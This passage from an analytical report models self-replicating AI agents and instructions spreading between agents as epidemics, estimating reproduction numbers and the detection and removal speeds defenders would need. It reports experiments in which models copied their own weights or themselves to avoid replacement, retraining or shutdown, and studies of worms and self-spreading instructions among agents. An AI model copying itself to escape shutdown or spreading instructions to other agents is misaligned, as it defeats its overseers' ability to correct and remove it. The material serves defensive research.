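This calculation assumes that every copy is as skilled as Opus 4.6, but the copies that Opus 4.6 installed in the tests were Qwen models, which succeeded much less often. Suppose one Opus agent keeps installing Qwen copies with an 81 per cent success rate, and those copies succeed 19 per cent of the time, their best measured rate. There would then be about 65 copies after twelve hours instead of 13,000. To reach 13,000, Opus would have to copy its own weights, which agents on hosted models cannot do without first stealing them.

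Palisade's researchers call the simulation an upper limit for other reasons. The test machines had weak defences, and the agents knew which ones to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful graphics processors, and stronger defences would stop most attempts immediately. If defences stopped nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the simple calculation would give three or four copies after twelve hours. The population would still double every 6.7 hours, because the calculation doesn't include any removal of copies. Better defences would give people more time to respond, but they would still have to delete the copies.

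### Cheap household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread on cheap internet-connected devices, such as unbranded television boxes and smart ovens, without using data-centre processors.

Anthropic's most complete test used emulated Android devices in an isolated network. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the researchers placed a worm driven by the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on one device, and the agent then acted on its own. It reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the fifth. But it installed a much smaller model on them, Llama 3.1 8B, just as Opus had installed Qwen. The researchers had also removed some security steps, so the agent could get into the devices without authenticating.

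Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters did worse. They could complete many of the individual steps but usually failed to complete the full sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). Anthropic expects small models to match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

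Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware is one of the harder steps in self-copying. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model did it on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers then tested whether it could learn from earlier failures by passing notes from one agent to the next for six generations. The success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, without changes to the model's weights. Advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no difference, because the small model did not request the help it needed.

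Inherited notes can push a population past the threshold because they raise q from one generation to the next. Suppose each success adds one copy and 60 per cent of copies disappear during the time one attempt takes. At 45 per cent success, R is 0.75 and the population shrinks. At 61 per cent it is just above 1, and at 84 per cent it is 1.4, so the population would grow even if defenders deleted copies as fast as before. The example favours the agents, because the notes improved only the setup step, and finding and entering a device might not improve as much.

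Copying would be slow on television boxes. The researchers connected 15 of them, which cost about $55 each, and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them by hand. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026). Anthropic estimated that an AI replicator running at about 0.3 tokens per second would need one to two days to reach another host, mostly to set up the model. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), a Czech news article, gives setup times of 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

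If a copy fits on one device and gains a new host every one to two days, the copying rate b is 0.5 to 1 per day. Defenders would win if copies lasted less than a day or two on average. If a copy needs 15 boxes and gains one every one to two days, it takes 15 to 30 days to collect enough for a second copy, so b falls to between 0.03 and 0.07 per day. Even removal that takes a couple of weeks on average would then keep R below 1. The smaller models that fit on a single device have not yet completed the sequence.

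The supply of hosts would be very large. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of such television boxes and cheap routers, contained more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet of that size could host about 133,000 copies, with roughly the combined computing power of 40 data-centre processors. The copies would do little useful work for their number, but the devices' owners would be scattered across millions of homes.

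Anthropic's study also treats the worm as an epidemic and suggests ways to push the worm's reproduction number below 1. Stronger default security would reduce the number of open hosts, and internet providers could watch for large model transfers and quarantine infected devices. Anthropic has not demonstrated a replicator on real consumer devices and calls its projection a rough estimate.

An academic study published in June 2026 described a worm that works out its attack while running, to suit the machine it has reached. Older worms such as Mirai, which spread among household devices in 2016, could use only built-in methods, so each worked on a limited range of devices. An adaptable worm has more possible hosts. The researchers tested their worm in an isolated network and withheld some details to prevent misuse.

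### When the threat of deletion causes copying

The model in the previous section treats b and d as independent, so deleting copies faster does not change how fast the rest copy. Several experiments suggest this may be wrong for some agents, because they tried to copy themselves when they learned that someone intended to replace them or shut them down.

Air and colleagues collect several of these results. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, more than half of the models tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that a new model would replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights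 in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. As Air and colleagues report these results, only the last includes a comparison showing how much the threat changed the behaviour, and that threat was retraining, not deletion.

Pan and colleagues also tested copying in response to a shutdown. They describe cases in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people planned to shut it down and successfully copied itself without being told to. In the earlier Fudan paper, the researchers had told the system to copy itself when a shutdown notice arrived, so they did not test whether it would do so unprompted. UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as capability rose. This behaviour therefore probably needs a particular trigger.

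A small change to the model shows what the behaviour would do to the threshold. Let each copy make b new copies per day as before, and let α (alpha) be the average number of extra copies it makes because it notices that its removal is coming. Over its lifetime it then makes

R = b/d + α

copies. In the earlier example with b = 0.2 and d = 0.25, R was 0.8 and the population shrank. If α is 0.3, R becomes 1.1 and the same population grows. Defenders now need a removal rate above b/(1 − α), which is about 0.29 per day instead of 0.2. If α reaches 1, no amount of deletion works, because each copy replaces itself in response to being deleted.

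The size of α depends on whether the agent has any warning. Multiplying the highest rate of attempts in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, 80 per cent, by the 81 per cent success rate of Opus 4.6 gives about 0.65. A value that high would nearly triple the removal rate that defenders need. But this estimate combines different models in different settings and assumes that every copy has enough time to react. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, so if defenders cut off access within a few minutes, most agents would have too little time and α would be close to zero. Agents that copy themselves only when threatened, and make at most one copy each time, can't sustain a population, because R then equals α and stays below 1.

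### Would anyone notice?

Outside security experts doubted that the results of Palisade's study would carry over to real networks. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic, and that the target machines were vulnerable by design. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agents performed fairly standard intrusion tasks. He was more worried about criminals using AI to speed up existing attacks than about an AI spreading by itself.

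The size of the transfers supports the objection. The largest Qwen model in the tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and sending it within 45 minutes requires a connection of more than 350 megabits per second. If 13,000 copies each received these weights in twelve hours, the total traffic would be about 1.5 million gigabytes. Even spread over many networks, this traffic would be much more noticeable than that of a worm like Code Red, whose entire program was tiny.

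Air and colleagues accept that copying leaves visible signs, including model transfers and unusual activity on graphics processors. But they argue that people who run such hardware routinely move models between machines, so a large transfer alone doesn't stand out. The agents also set up their copies in different ways, which makes it harder to recognise them all by one pattern. A new copy appeared every 30 to 60 minutes, while companies, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

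The reply is convincing about speed, since even a slow copier has plenty of time if a company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. It is less convincing about whether anyone would notice. The ten-day figure covers intruders in general, many of whom try hard to stay hidden, whereas an agent that takes over a company's expensive processors would probably disrupt work that somebody is waiting for. An agent on household devices would be harder to notice, because most models that fit on them are only a few gigabytes and the owner of a television box rarely checks what it sends. The internet provider is the most likely to notice in that case.

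Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easier to break into than real systems, which would have firewalls, limits on repeated requests and software that detects intruders. Real web applications also rarely expose the login details that let the agents take over the whole machine. The researchers argue that other work already shows hacking ability improving, and that their own contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. That is reasonable for a study of capability, but the 81 per cent can't be used as the value of q on the open internet.

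### The missing parts of the copying rate

The time it takes to find a host may matter more than any of the measured rates. Palisade named the target in the agent's instructions, so the search took no time. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers that have suitable processors and can be reached over the internet, but they did not test this at scale. If an agent as capable as Opus 4.6 needs a day to find each candidate and succeeds 81 per cent of the time, it takes about 1.3 days to copy itself. With a week-long search it takes nearly nine days, and with a month-long search it takes 37. For the population to grow, copies would have to survive at least as long as it takes to make one, which was about an hour in the simulator. Search time, which nobody has measured, could therefore change the removal rate needed to stop growth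 by a factor of several hundred.

Agents that rent their hosts would also have to earn the rent, as in Segerie's example. Air and colleagues estimate that one processor able to run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair needed for the largest costs $5 to $8. Running a copy of a smaller model for ten days would cost $240 to $480. The Fudan and Palisade researchers supplied all the machines, so their tests don't show whether an agent could earn that much. RepliBench tested the abilities involved one at a time and found models weakest at the identity checks that a paying customer would face.

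The end-to-end tests also all involved installing model weights, so they don't measure how fast agents copy themselves when they copy only a few text files and use a hosted model. Such agents might copy themselves much faster.

Finally, nobody deleted copies during any of these experiments. The researchers stopped a test when they had their answer, so the copies' lifetimes reflect the researchers' decisions. The tests therefore provide a success rate and a copying time under favourable conditions, but no estimate of d.

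## Measured reproduction numbers among communicating agents

The self-copying tests can't give a value of R because they have no removal rate. Researchers have estimated R for AI agents mainly by studying how behaviour spreads between agents that are already running. An agent counts as infected once it has adopted an instruction and is likely to pass it on. It counts as removed when someone resets it by restoring its files and memory to a clean state, and R is the number of agents it infects before then. The agent survives the reset and goes back to work.

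### Agents that can catch it again

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested whether a self-spreading instruction could pass between agents that run on OpenClaw. They ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using five models. A trial succeeded only if the instruction survived a restart of the newly infected agent, took effect after the restart and then went out to other agents. This happened in 63 per cent of trials, ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. In all 90 further trials, the instruction was still present after five restarts. Infected agents never removed the instruction themselves, so removing it required outside help.

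The researchers then put the success rates into a model of 40,000 agents, roughly the number of OpenClaw agents running at the time. In each cycle, every infected agent contacts five others, and each contact succeeds at the measured rate. People clean a fixed share of infected agents per cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the instruction again, as in the SIS model. The infected share of all agents settles at 95 to 97 per cent if people clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, and at 37 to 58 per cent if they clean 50 per cent.

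Zhang and colleagues label their curves with an "R0" of 2.0 to 4.2, which is five contacts multiplied by the success rate. This is the number of infections that one agent causes in a single cycle, and it leaves out removal. An agent that causes only 0.5 infections per cycle can still start an outbreak if it stays infected for many cycles. To include removal, let m be the number of new infections per infected agent per cycle, and let γ (gamma) be the share of infected agents that people clean. The model converts both to continuous rates, which gives

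R = ln(1 + m) / (−ln(1 − γ))

At 5 per cent cleaning, this R is between 21 and 32. At 50 per cent it is between 1.6 and 2.4.

The cleaning rate that ends the outbreak follows from the same equations. Over one cycle, an infected agent turns into 1 + m infected agents, and cleaning leaves a share 1 − γ of them. Their number shrinks if (1 + m)(1 − γ) is below 1, so defenders need

γ > m/(1 + m)

When m is 2, for example, one infected agent becomes three, and people have to clean more than two of the three.

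| Model behind the agents | Success rate | m | R at 50% cleaning | Still infected at 50% cleaning | Cleaning needed per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.00 | 1.6 | 37% | 67% |
| Average of five models | 63% | 3.15 | 2.1 | 51% | 76% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.20 | 2.4 | 58% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues' model shows only that cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle isn't enough to prevent a large outbreak. This doesn't support their stronger conclusion that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent one. Whether people could clean 81 per cent depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't specify. If a cycle is a day, owners would need to reset most infected agents within a day, which is demanding but possible. But agents can interact much faster than that. In one recorded exchange, an agent first tried to infect another less than two minutes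 after receiving the message that infected it, and people couldn't clean agents fast enough to keep up with that pace.

Reducing contact makes cleaning much easier. At the average success rate, cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle ends the outbreak if each agent contacts only one other instead of five. The projection may overestimate contact, because it assumes that every infected agent keeps meeting the whole population. A real agent probably talks mostly to the same few others, and once it has infected them, it has no others to infect until someone resets them. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread outside the laboratory, partly because people might notice suspicious requests.

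The projection is too optimistic in that it leaves out agents that passed the instruction on without carrying out its harmful part. With Kimi-K2.5, 55 per cent of trials led to onward spread, compared with the 40 per cent that the model uses. Using the onward rates instead raises the cleaning needed from 67–81 per cent to 73–83 per cent. Restricting which commands agents could run reduced the harmful actions to zero, but 70 per cent of trials still led to onward spread, compared with 76 per cent without the restriction. Owners who reset an agent only after they see damage would never reset agents that spread the instruction without causing any.

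Running the agents' tools inside an isolated container stopped the spread. But none of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could analyse had this protection switched on.

### Spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) came closer to measuring R directly because it traced which agent infected which. It simulated groups of 30 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The assistants couldn't message each other, but they read and wrote files that their users shared. Each run started with three infected files and lasted up to 60 time steps. The study tested each of four models in three such groups, for 12 runs in total.

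| Model | Assistants infected by the end | R, infected in steps 0–15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

Across all four models, an assistant infected in the first 15 steps infected 1.66 others on average. The reproduction number later fell below 1 because uninfected assistants ran out, not because anyone removed the infection. In the smaller simulations, infected assistants almost always kept the instruction in memory. Assistants infected late also had less time to infect others, which lowered the later values further.

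R has to fall in a closed group. In the 12 runs, 318 assistants became infected, including 32 that held the infected files at the start. The other 286 infections average at most 0.9 per infected assistant. Because the starting cases count as infected but were not infected by another assistant, the average over a whole outbreak in a closed group is always below 1, even when the outbreak reaches everyone. Only the early value indicates whether an outbreak can grow.

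These numbers still give a rough idea of how much removal would have been enough. The median generation interval was ten steps. If people reset a share d of infected assistants per step, an assistant is still infected after ten steps, and able to cause an infection due then, with a probability of about e^(−10d). R is then about 1.66e^(−10d), which drops below 1 when d is above 0.05. People would therefore have had to reset each infected assistant within about 20 steps on average. In a larger group, where uninfected assistants run out later, they would probably have to be faster.

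Resetting assistants would work less well than this because files also carry the infection. In one DeepSeek run, a file that an assistant wrote at step 5 directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. Those infections and the ones that followed from them made up 22 of the run's 30. Resetting the assistant that wrote the file would have left the file in circulation, and it could have infected that assistant again.

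The early values of R are weak evidence about spread in real offices. They are based on only 19 to 30 early infections per model, and the researchers built the sharing networks so that outbreaks would "neither die out nor saturate trivially", so an R moderately above 1 is partly a result of the design. An outside service run by the attacker also restored the instruction's full wording whenever an assistant sent it a file. The researchers tested spread without this service on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in groups of 3 to 12. One infected file then infected 21 per cent of assistants on average, compared with 32 to 73 per cent for the four main models with the service. The infection reached a third assistant in a row in only 12 per cent of runs.

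### A few agents cause most infections

Individual assistants varied widely around these averages. In the 30-person groups, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of all transmissions. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. Each had more assistants reading its files than any other assistant in its run.

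Some of this unevenness is due to chance. If every assistant infected 0.9 others on average and differed only by chance, about 41 per cent would infect nobody, and the top 20 per cent would cause a little over half of the transmissions. The GPT-5.6 Luna runs look much like this. No assistant in them infected more than three others, and the top 20 per cent caused 49 per cent of transmissions. With the other three models, the top 20 per cent caused between 65 and 80 per cent of transmissions, which is more than chance explains.

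Concentrated spread helps defenders who can identify the main spreaders in advance. Among assistants infected in the first 30 steps, the 20 per cent that spread the infection most caused 62 per cent of transmissions. If defenders had stopped these assistants before they infected anyone, the early R would have fallen from 1.66 to about 0.6. Stopping a random 20 per cent would have lowered it only to about 1.3.

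The first figure is a best case, because nobody knows who the top spreaders are until afterwards. The number of people who read an agent's files seems to help predict this, and a company could measure it before any outbreak. Two of the three largest spreaders were infected within the first five steps, so timing matters too. Protecting widely read agents beforehand, or screening the files they share, would probably work better than trying to reset them quickly once an outbreak starts.

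Uneven spread also makes outbreaks more likely to die out by chance, just as rare bursts of copying do. Epidemiologists describe unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k, which is small when a few individuals cause most infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives a k of 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, within the range of estimates for SARS and COVID-19. If a single infected agent starts an outbreak, the probability x that it dies out solves

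x = (1 + R(1 − x)/k)^(−k)

With Kimi-K2.6's early R of 2.12, the chance x that an outbreak started by one agent dies out is about 68 per cent. It would be about 17 per cent if agents differed only by chance in how many others they infected. These figures are rough, because the agent that infected 19 others raises both R and the unevenness for this model.

### How many contacts are enough

An agent's R also depends on how many others it meets, which the researchers in both studies largely fixed. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead measured the chance that a single meeting passes on an idea or instruction. They had an infected agent and a clean one exchange a few messages, then wiped both agents' conversation history, leaving only what the agents had written into their files. Newly infected agents went on to meet clean ones in the next round. Because the number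 of infected agents could have grown exponentially, the researchers ran the same number of meetings in every round and recorded the share in which the clean agent was infected.

If each meeting succeeds with probability p and an infected agent meets n clean agents before its reset, it infects np of them on average. R is therefore np, and an outbreak can grow only if

n > 1/p

In the tests of instructions to carry out a specific action, the first agent passed the instruction on in 61 per cent of its meetings. For later agents, success depended on where they had stored the instruction. The 88 per cent that kept it in a file they load at every start succeeded 55 per cent of the time. The rest kept it in other files and succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it. The average for later agents is about 50 per cent, so each needs to meet more than two others for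 the instruction to keep spreading.

The success rate, p, fell slightly at the second round and then stayed mostly constant. R = np describes a whole outbreak only if p doesn't fall from one generation to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that each step succeeded 74 per cent of the time when agents passed the instruction on in their own words, compared with 86 to 96 per cent when they passed it on unchanged.

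The content can also change while the spread continues. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested ideologies instead of actions, some kept infecting new agents at the same rate even as their original idea faded. One message about the rights of AI systems became a general appeal for agents to treat each other as real, so its R no longer described the spread of the original idea.

Under the contact rule, an agent that meets ten new agents a day and infects half of them causes five infections a day, so people would have to reset it within about five hours on average to keep R below 1. An agent that meets one new agent a week and also infects half of them would have to stay infected for more than two weeks for R to exceed 1.

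A p of 0.5 is close to a worst case for defenders, because the researchers refined the messages over many rounds of selection and reported the most successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to them, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having work to do often kept agents from passing the message on.

The simplest defence, a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions, also worked best and made the agent almost totally immune. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own files. Warning agents lowers R in the same way as closing hosts, so if R is 2, warning half of them brings it down to about 1.

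Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to make messages spread through posts on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. The same selection method failed to produce a message that spread. Their best result was a moderately successful hybrid that relied partly on ordinary malicious software. They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

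### Populations made up of different models

In these tests, the agents in a simulated population usually ran on the same model. Real populations are mixed, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, gives a way to calculate R for them. It describes three processes. An agent occasionally starts doing something harmful by itself, other agents adopt the behaviour when they receive the first agent's work, and infected agents recover through self-correction, quarantine or a reset.

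To measure adoption, the researchers wrote 20 simulated work scenarios. For each one, a model with weakened safeguards produced an unfinished piece of harmful work, and the tested agent was told to continue it. The four models in the main test caused harm in 0 to 5 per cent of cases on normal tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent after receiving the harmful work. Each model was also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to finish the inherited work than to obey a direct request for the same harmful act.

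A low failure rate on normal tasks doesn't imply a low R, since it only determines how often outbreaks start. Even very rare failures become frequent in a large population. If one decision in 10,000 goes wrong and a company's agents make 10,000 independent decisions a day, the chance of at least one failure each day is 63 per cent. The benchmark can't detect failures this rare, because a model that caused no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

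In the table of agent types that gives R for a mixed population, the entry for infections passed from type A to type B is

K(A→B) = (λ/γ) × q

Here λ (lambda) is the rate at which the infected agent passes work to agents of type B, γ is now the rate at which agents of type A recover or get reset, and q is the probability that the receiving agent adopts the behaviour. The table is a matrix, and R, its long-run growth factor, is its largest eigenvalue.

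Suppose type A agents adopt harmful work 85 per cent of the time and type B agents 40 per cent, the harm rates measured for two of the models in the benchmark. Each infected agent passes on 1.5 pieces of work before it is reset. The table compares agents that share work evenly between the types with agents that send nine-tenths of it to their own type.

| Who receives the work | Infected agent | New A infections | New B infections | R for the population |
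| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both types equally | A | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| | B | 0.64 | 0.30 | |
| Mostly the same type | A | 1.15 | 0.06 | 1.16 |
| | B | 0.13 | 0.54 | |

For two types, the largest eigenvalue is

R = ½[K(A→A) + K(B→B) + √((K(A→A) − K(B→B))² + 4K(A→B)K(B→A))]

When the types mix evenly, an outbreak that starts with one agent infects 16 on average, including the first, and then ends. When agents interact mostly with their own type, the outbreak can grow without limit because the behaviour spreads easily among type A agents. This happens even though agents pass on just as much work and are no more susceptible.

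The matrix also shows where faster removal helps. In the second case, resetting type A agents 25 per cent faster lowers R from 1.16 to 0.93. Doing the same for type B agents leaves R at 1.16, because the outbreak doesn't depend on them.

These values of R are only illustrations. The Tencent researchers didn't measure how often agents pass work to each other, how quickly they recover, or R in any real system. Their benchmark tests a single hand-off once per scenario, and an agent that completes harmful work doesn't necessarily pass it on. In a separate check, they found that supposedly isolated test environments could exchange information through a shared network. They say the two results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

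The July attack on Hugging Face shows why a final count alone is weak evidence about R. According to the investigation that *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites, about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. If this had been an SIR epidemic that ran its course, reaching 58 per cent of these agents would imply an R of about 1.5. But the agents might have found the board independently or responded to the same instructions. In that case there was no chain of infections, and R does not apply.

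### From contagion to copying

The threshold for spread is calculated the same way for copying as for contagion, with copying attempts in place of contacts. Copying is probably also uneven, as contagion is, because a few copies with access to large accounts could make most of the new ones. Closing those accounts might lower R more than deleting many poorly funded copies. Nobody has measured how unevenly self-copying agents reproduce, because the tests so far followed separate attempts or single chains.

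The rates measured for messages spreading among agents don't apply to self-copying agents. A message can infect an agent within a minute or two, whereas copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, so defenders have more time to respond to each generation of copies. But they also have to find the copies. The owner of an infected assistant knows where it runs and can reset it without losing much. Warnings also help less against copying, since they protect the agents that receive them but don't stop another agent from installing itself on a computer.

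Contagion and copying could also reinforce each other. Suppose that a copy makes 0.6 new copies before its deletion and also persuades 0.6 running agents to join it. Neither process could sustain itself alone. If the recruits go on to copy and recruit at the same rates, every agent adds 1.2 others and the population grows. Defenders who counted only new copies would then measure 0.6 and wrongly expect the population to disappear. If the recruits only recruit and never copy, R is 0.6 and the population dies out.

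## Detection lag: how much copying happens before removal

Defenders can delete a copy only after they have found it. Suppose they find every copy, and each one runs for exactly L days before they remove it. L is the detection lag. A copy that makes b new copies per day then makes

R = bL

copies before its removal, so the population shrinks only if L is below 1/b. At 0.2 copies per day, the limit is five days. A lag of four days gives an R of 0.8, and a lag of ten days gives an R of 2. If a copy also needs s days to set itself up before it can copy, R is b(L − s), and defenders have s days more.

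A fixed lag of ten days gives the same R as a removal rate of 0.1 per day, but the population grows faster. No copy disappears early, and a copy's offspring start five days after it does on average, instead of ten. The growth rate r solves

r = b(1 − e^(−rL))

which gives 0.16 per day, so the population doubles every 4.3 days instead of 6.9. The chance that a single copy's line dies out also falls, from 50 per cent to 20.

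If lags vary, R is b times the mean lag, which can be much longer than the median. If defenders find nine copies in ten after two days and the tenth after 60, the median lag is two days but the mean is 7.8. With b at 0.2 copies per day, R is then about 1.6, even though defenders find most copies quickly. The ten-day figure for ordinary intrusions that Air and colleagues quote is a median, so the mean is probably longer.

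### Noticing, attributing and deleting

The lag has three parts: the time to notice that something is wrong, the time to work out what is running and where it came from, and the time to delete it. If these take three days, two days and one day, L is six days, and R is 1.2 at 0.2 copies per day. Copying continues through all three stages, so cutting a day and a half from the total lowers R to 0.9, whichever stages the time comes from.

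Defenders can stop the copying before they finish all three stages. If they cut off a suspicious machine's network access as soon as they notice it, the lag that matters for R is three days, and R is 0.6. They can then investigate for as long as they need. But every false alarm interrupts somebody's legitimate work, so companies may be reluctant to act this way until they have seen an attack.

Once defenders have worked out what one copy is, they may recognise the next one almost immediately, so the first copy usually has a longer detection lag than later ones.

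### How many copies exist at the first discovery

Until somebody finds the first copy, the population grows at the full copying rate b, and one copy becomes e^(bt) copies on average after t days. If b is 0.2 per day, that is about 55 copies after 20 days, 400 after 30 and 3,000 after 40. The population in Palisade's simulator doubled every 53 minutes, and at that speed it would take less than eight hours to reach 400 copies.

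Thirty days without a discovery may be too pessimistic, because a larger population gives people more chances to notice a copy. Let h be the chance per day that somebody notices any given copy. At any population size, the next event is a new copy with probability b/(b + h) or the first discovery with probability h/(b + h). The average number of new copies before the first discovery is therefore b/h.

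If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of discovery per day, defenders make their first discovery after 20 new copies on average. For the population to reach 400 before the first discovery, the chance has to be about one in 2,000 per day. Ordinary intrusions go undetected for a median of ten days, which corresponds to about 7 per cent per day if the chance is constant. With that chance, the first discovery comes after about three new copies. So a population of hundreds is likely at this copying rate only if the copies are much harder to notice than ordinary intruders.

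Finding one copy doesn't reveal the others. In a population that grows at 0.2 per day, half the copies are less than 3.5 days old, and many of them may not have done anything noticeable yet. Defenders have to bring the lag for all copies below five days. Just to hold the population at 400 copies, they would have to delete 80 a day, which may be more than their staff can handle.

### How fast defenders had to react to worms

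After Code Red, Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied the same problem in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). They simulated a similar worm that could infect 360,000 machines and tried ten random Internet addresses per second. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95 per cent certainty, it kept the worm to 1 per cent of those machines after 24 hours.

One study compared two defences against a computer worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from an infected machine, and defenders have to do this separately for each one. It was fully effective if they reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering blocks the worm's own code, so a single detection is enough to stop it everywhere, and it was fully effective if defenders reacted within two hours of the first infection.

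The 20 minutes follow from R = bL. An infected machine making ten tries per second among 4.3 billion addresses takes about 20 minutes on average to find one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines, so 1/b is 20 minutes. Content filtering stops the whole population at once, so the important quantity is the population's size when filtering begins. In two hours, one infected machine becomes about 400, the same growth as the slow agent's in 30 days.

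Faster worms leave defenders much less time to react. Moore and colleagues found that, to limit a worm that tries 100 addresses per second to 10 per cent of machines, defenders had to start blacklisting within three minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses per second, content filtering had to start within two minutes. Because Code Red had shown that human administrators could not routinely respond in less than a day, Moore and colleagues concluded that containment had to be automatic.

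Fast filtering also couldn't make up for incomplete coverage. When only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, they covered nearly all routes between vulnerable machines. But a worm making 100 infection attempts per second could still reach 18 per cent of machines through the few open routes, however fast the filters reacted.

Blacklisting is probably a better comparison for AI agents than content filtering. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm's code were different on every machine, each copy would need its own filter, and content filtering would be no better than blacklisting. Palisade's tests showed that agents already vary how they set up their copies, and a filter that blocked a public weights file would also block its legitimate users. Defenders would then mostly have to find copies one at a time, and the lag for each copy would have to stay below 1/b.

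### Copying that happens before detection

The formula R = bL assumes that copies reproduce at a steady rate. Infected people don't infect others at a steady rate, and epidemiologists have a criterion that allows for this. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied when health officials can stop an outbreak by isolating people who show symptoms. R0 is the value of R before any countermeasures, and θ (theta) is the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms or from people who never develop any. If officials isolate everyone as soon as symptoms appear, each infected person still infects R0θ others. Isolation alone therefore works only if

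R0 × θ < 1

If isolation succeeds for only a share ε (epsilon) of people with symptoms, R is R0(1 − ε + εθ).

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four infections. The last column of the table shows their product, which is the value of R that remains under perfect isolation.

| Infection | R0 | θ | R under perfect isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS | 2–4 | below 11% | below 0.44 |
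| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 0–2 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | up to 10.5 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% | above 0.8, up to about 5 |

SARS was relatively easy to control because patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill. HIV spreads less easily than smallpox, but isolating AIDS patients would have done little because most transmission happens before AIDS develops. Slow isolation has the same effect as a high θ. In Hong Kong, SARS patients got to hospital faster as the outbreak went on, but still took two days or more.

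For AI copies, θ is the share of a copy's lifetime copying that happens before its removal. Suppose a copy would run for D days if left alone, makes b copies per day at a constant rate, and is removed after L days. Then R0 is bD and θ is L/D, so R0θ is bL. For example, a copy that makes 0.2 copies per day for 50 days makes ten. Removing it after four days allows 8 per cent of that copying, so R is 0.8, as before.

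The two conditions give different results when copying is uneven. Suppose an agent would make four copies in 20 days, which also averages 0.2 per day, but makes two of them on the first day as backups. With a lag of four days, bL is 0.8, but the real R is at least 2. To stop this population, defenders would have to remove most copies within a day of their creation.

The signs that reveal a copy matter as much as how fast it copies. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that SARS may have been far easier to control than COVID-19 because some SARS patients developed symptoms before they could infect others. A copy that has to receive a hundred-gigabyte weights file shows a similar early sign, because the transfer happens before the copy can run. An agent that consists of a few text files and uses a hosted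 model shows no such sign, so by this measure it would be closer to influenza.

Defenders may also detect a copy by noticing it copy itself. Suppose they notice each act of copying with probability p and immediately delete the copy responsible, and nothing else reveals or removes copies. Each copy then makes 1/p new copies on average, including the one whose creation was noticed. This average is never below 1, even if defenders notice all copying, because each copy has already replaced itself when they delete it. If they also delete the new copy, each copy leaves (1 − p)/p new copies on average, which is below 1 if they notice more than half of all copying.

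Faster deletion can reduce only the copying that happens after the first sign. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* makes the equivalent point about the disease. As patients reach hospital sooner, R falls, but people with few symptoms account for a larger share of the remaining transmission. The paper concludes that controlling visible cases alone will fail if R0θ is still above 1 when isolation is immediate. Defenders who already delete copies quickly would gain more from finding an earlier sign than from deleting faster.

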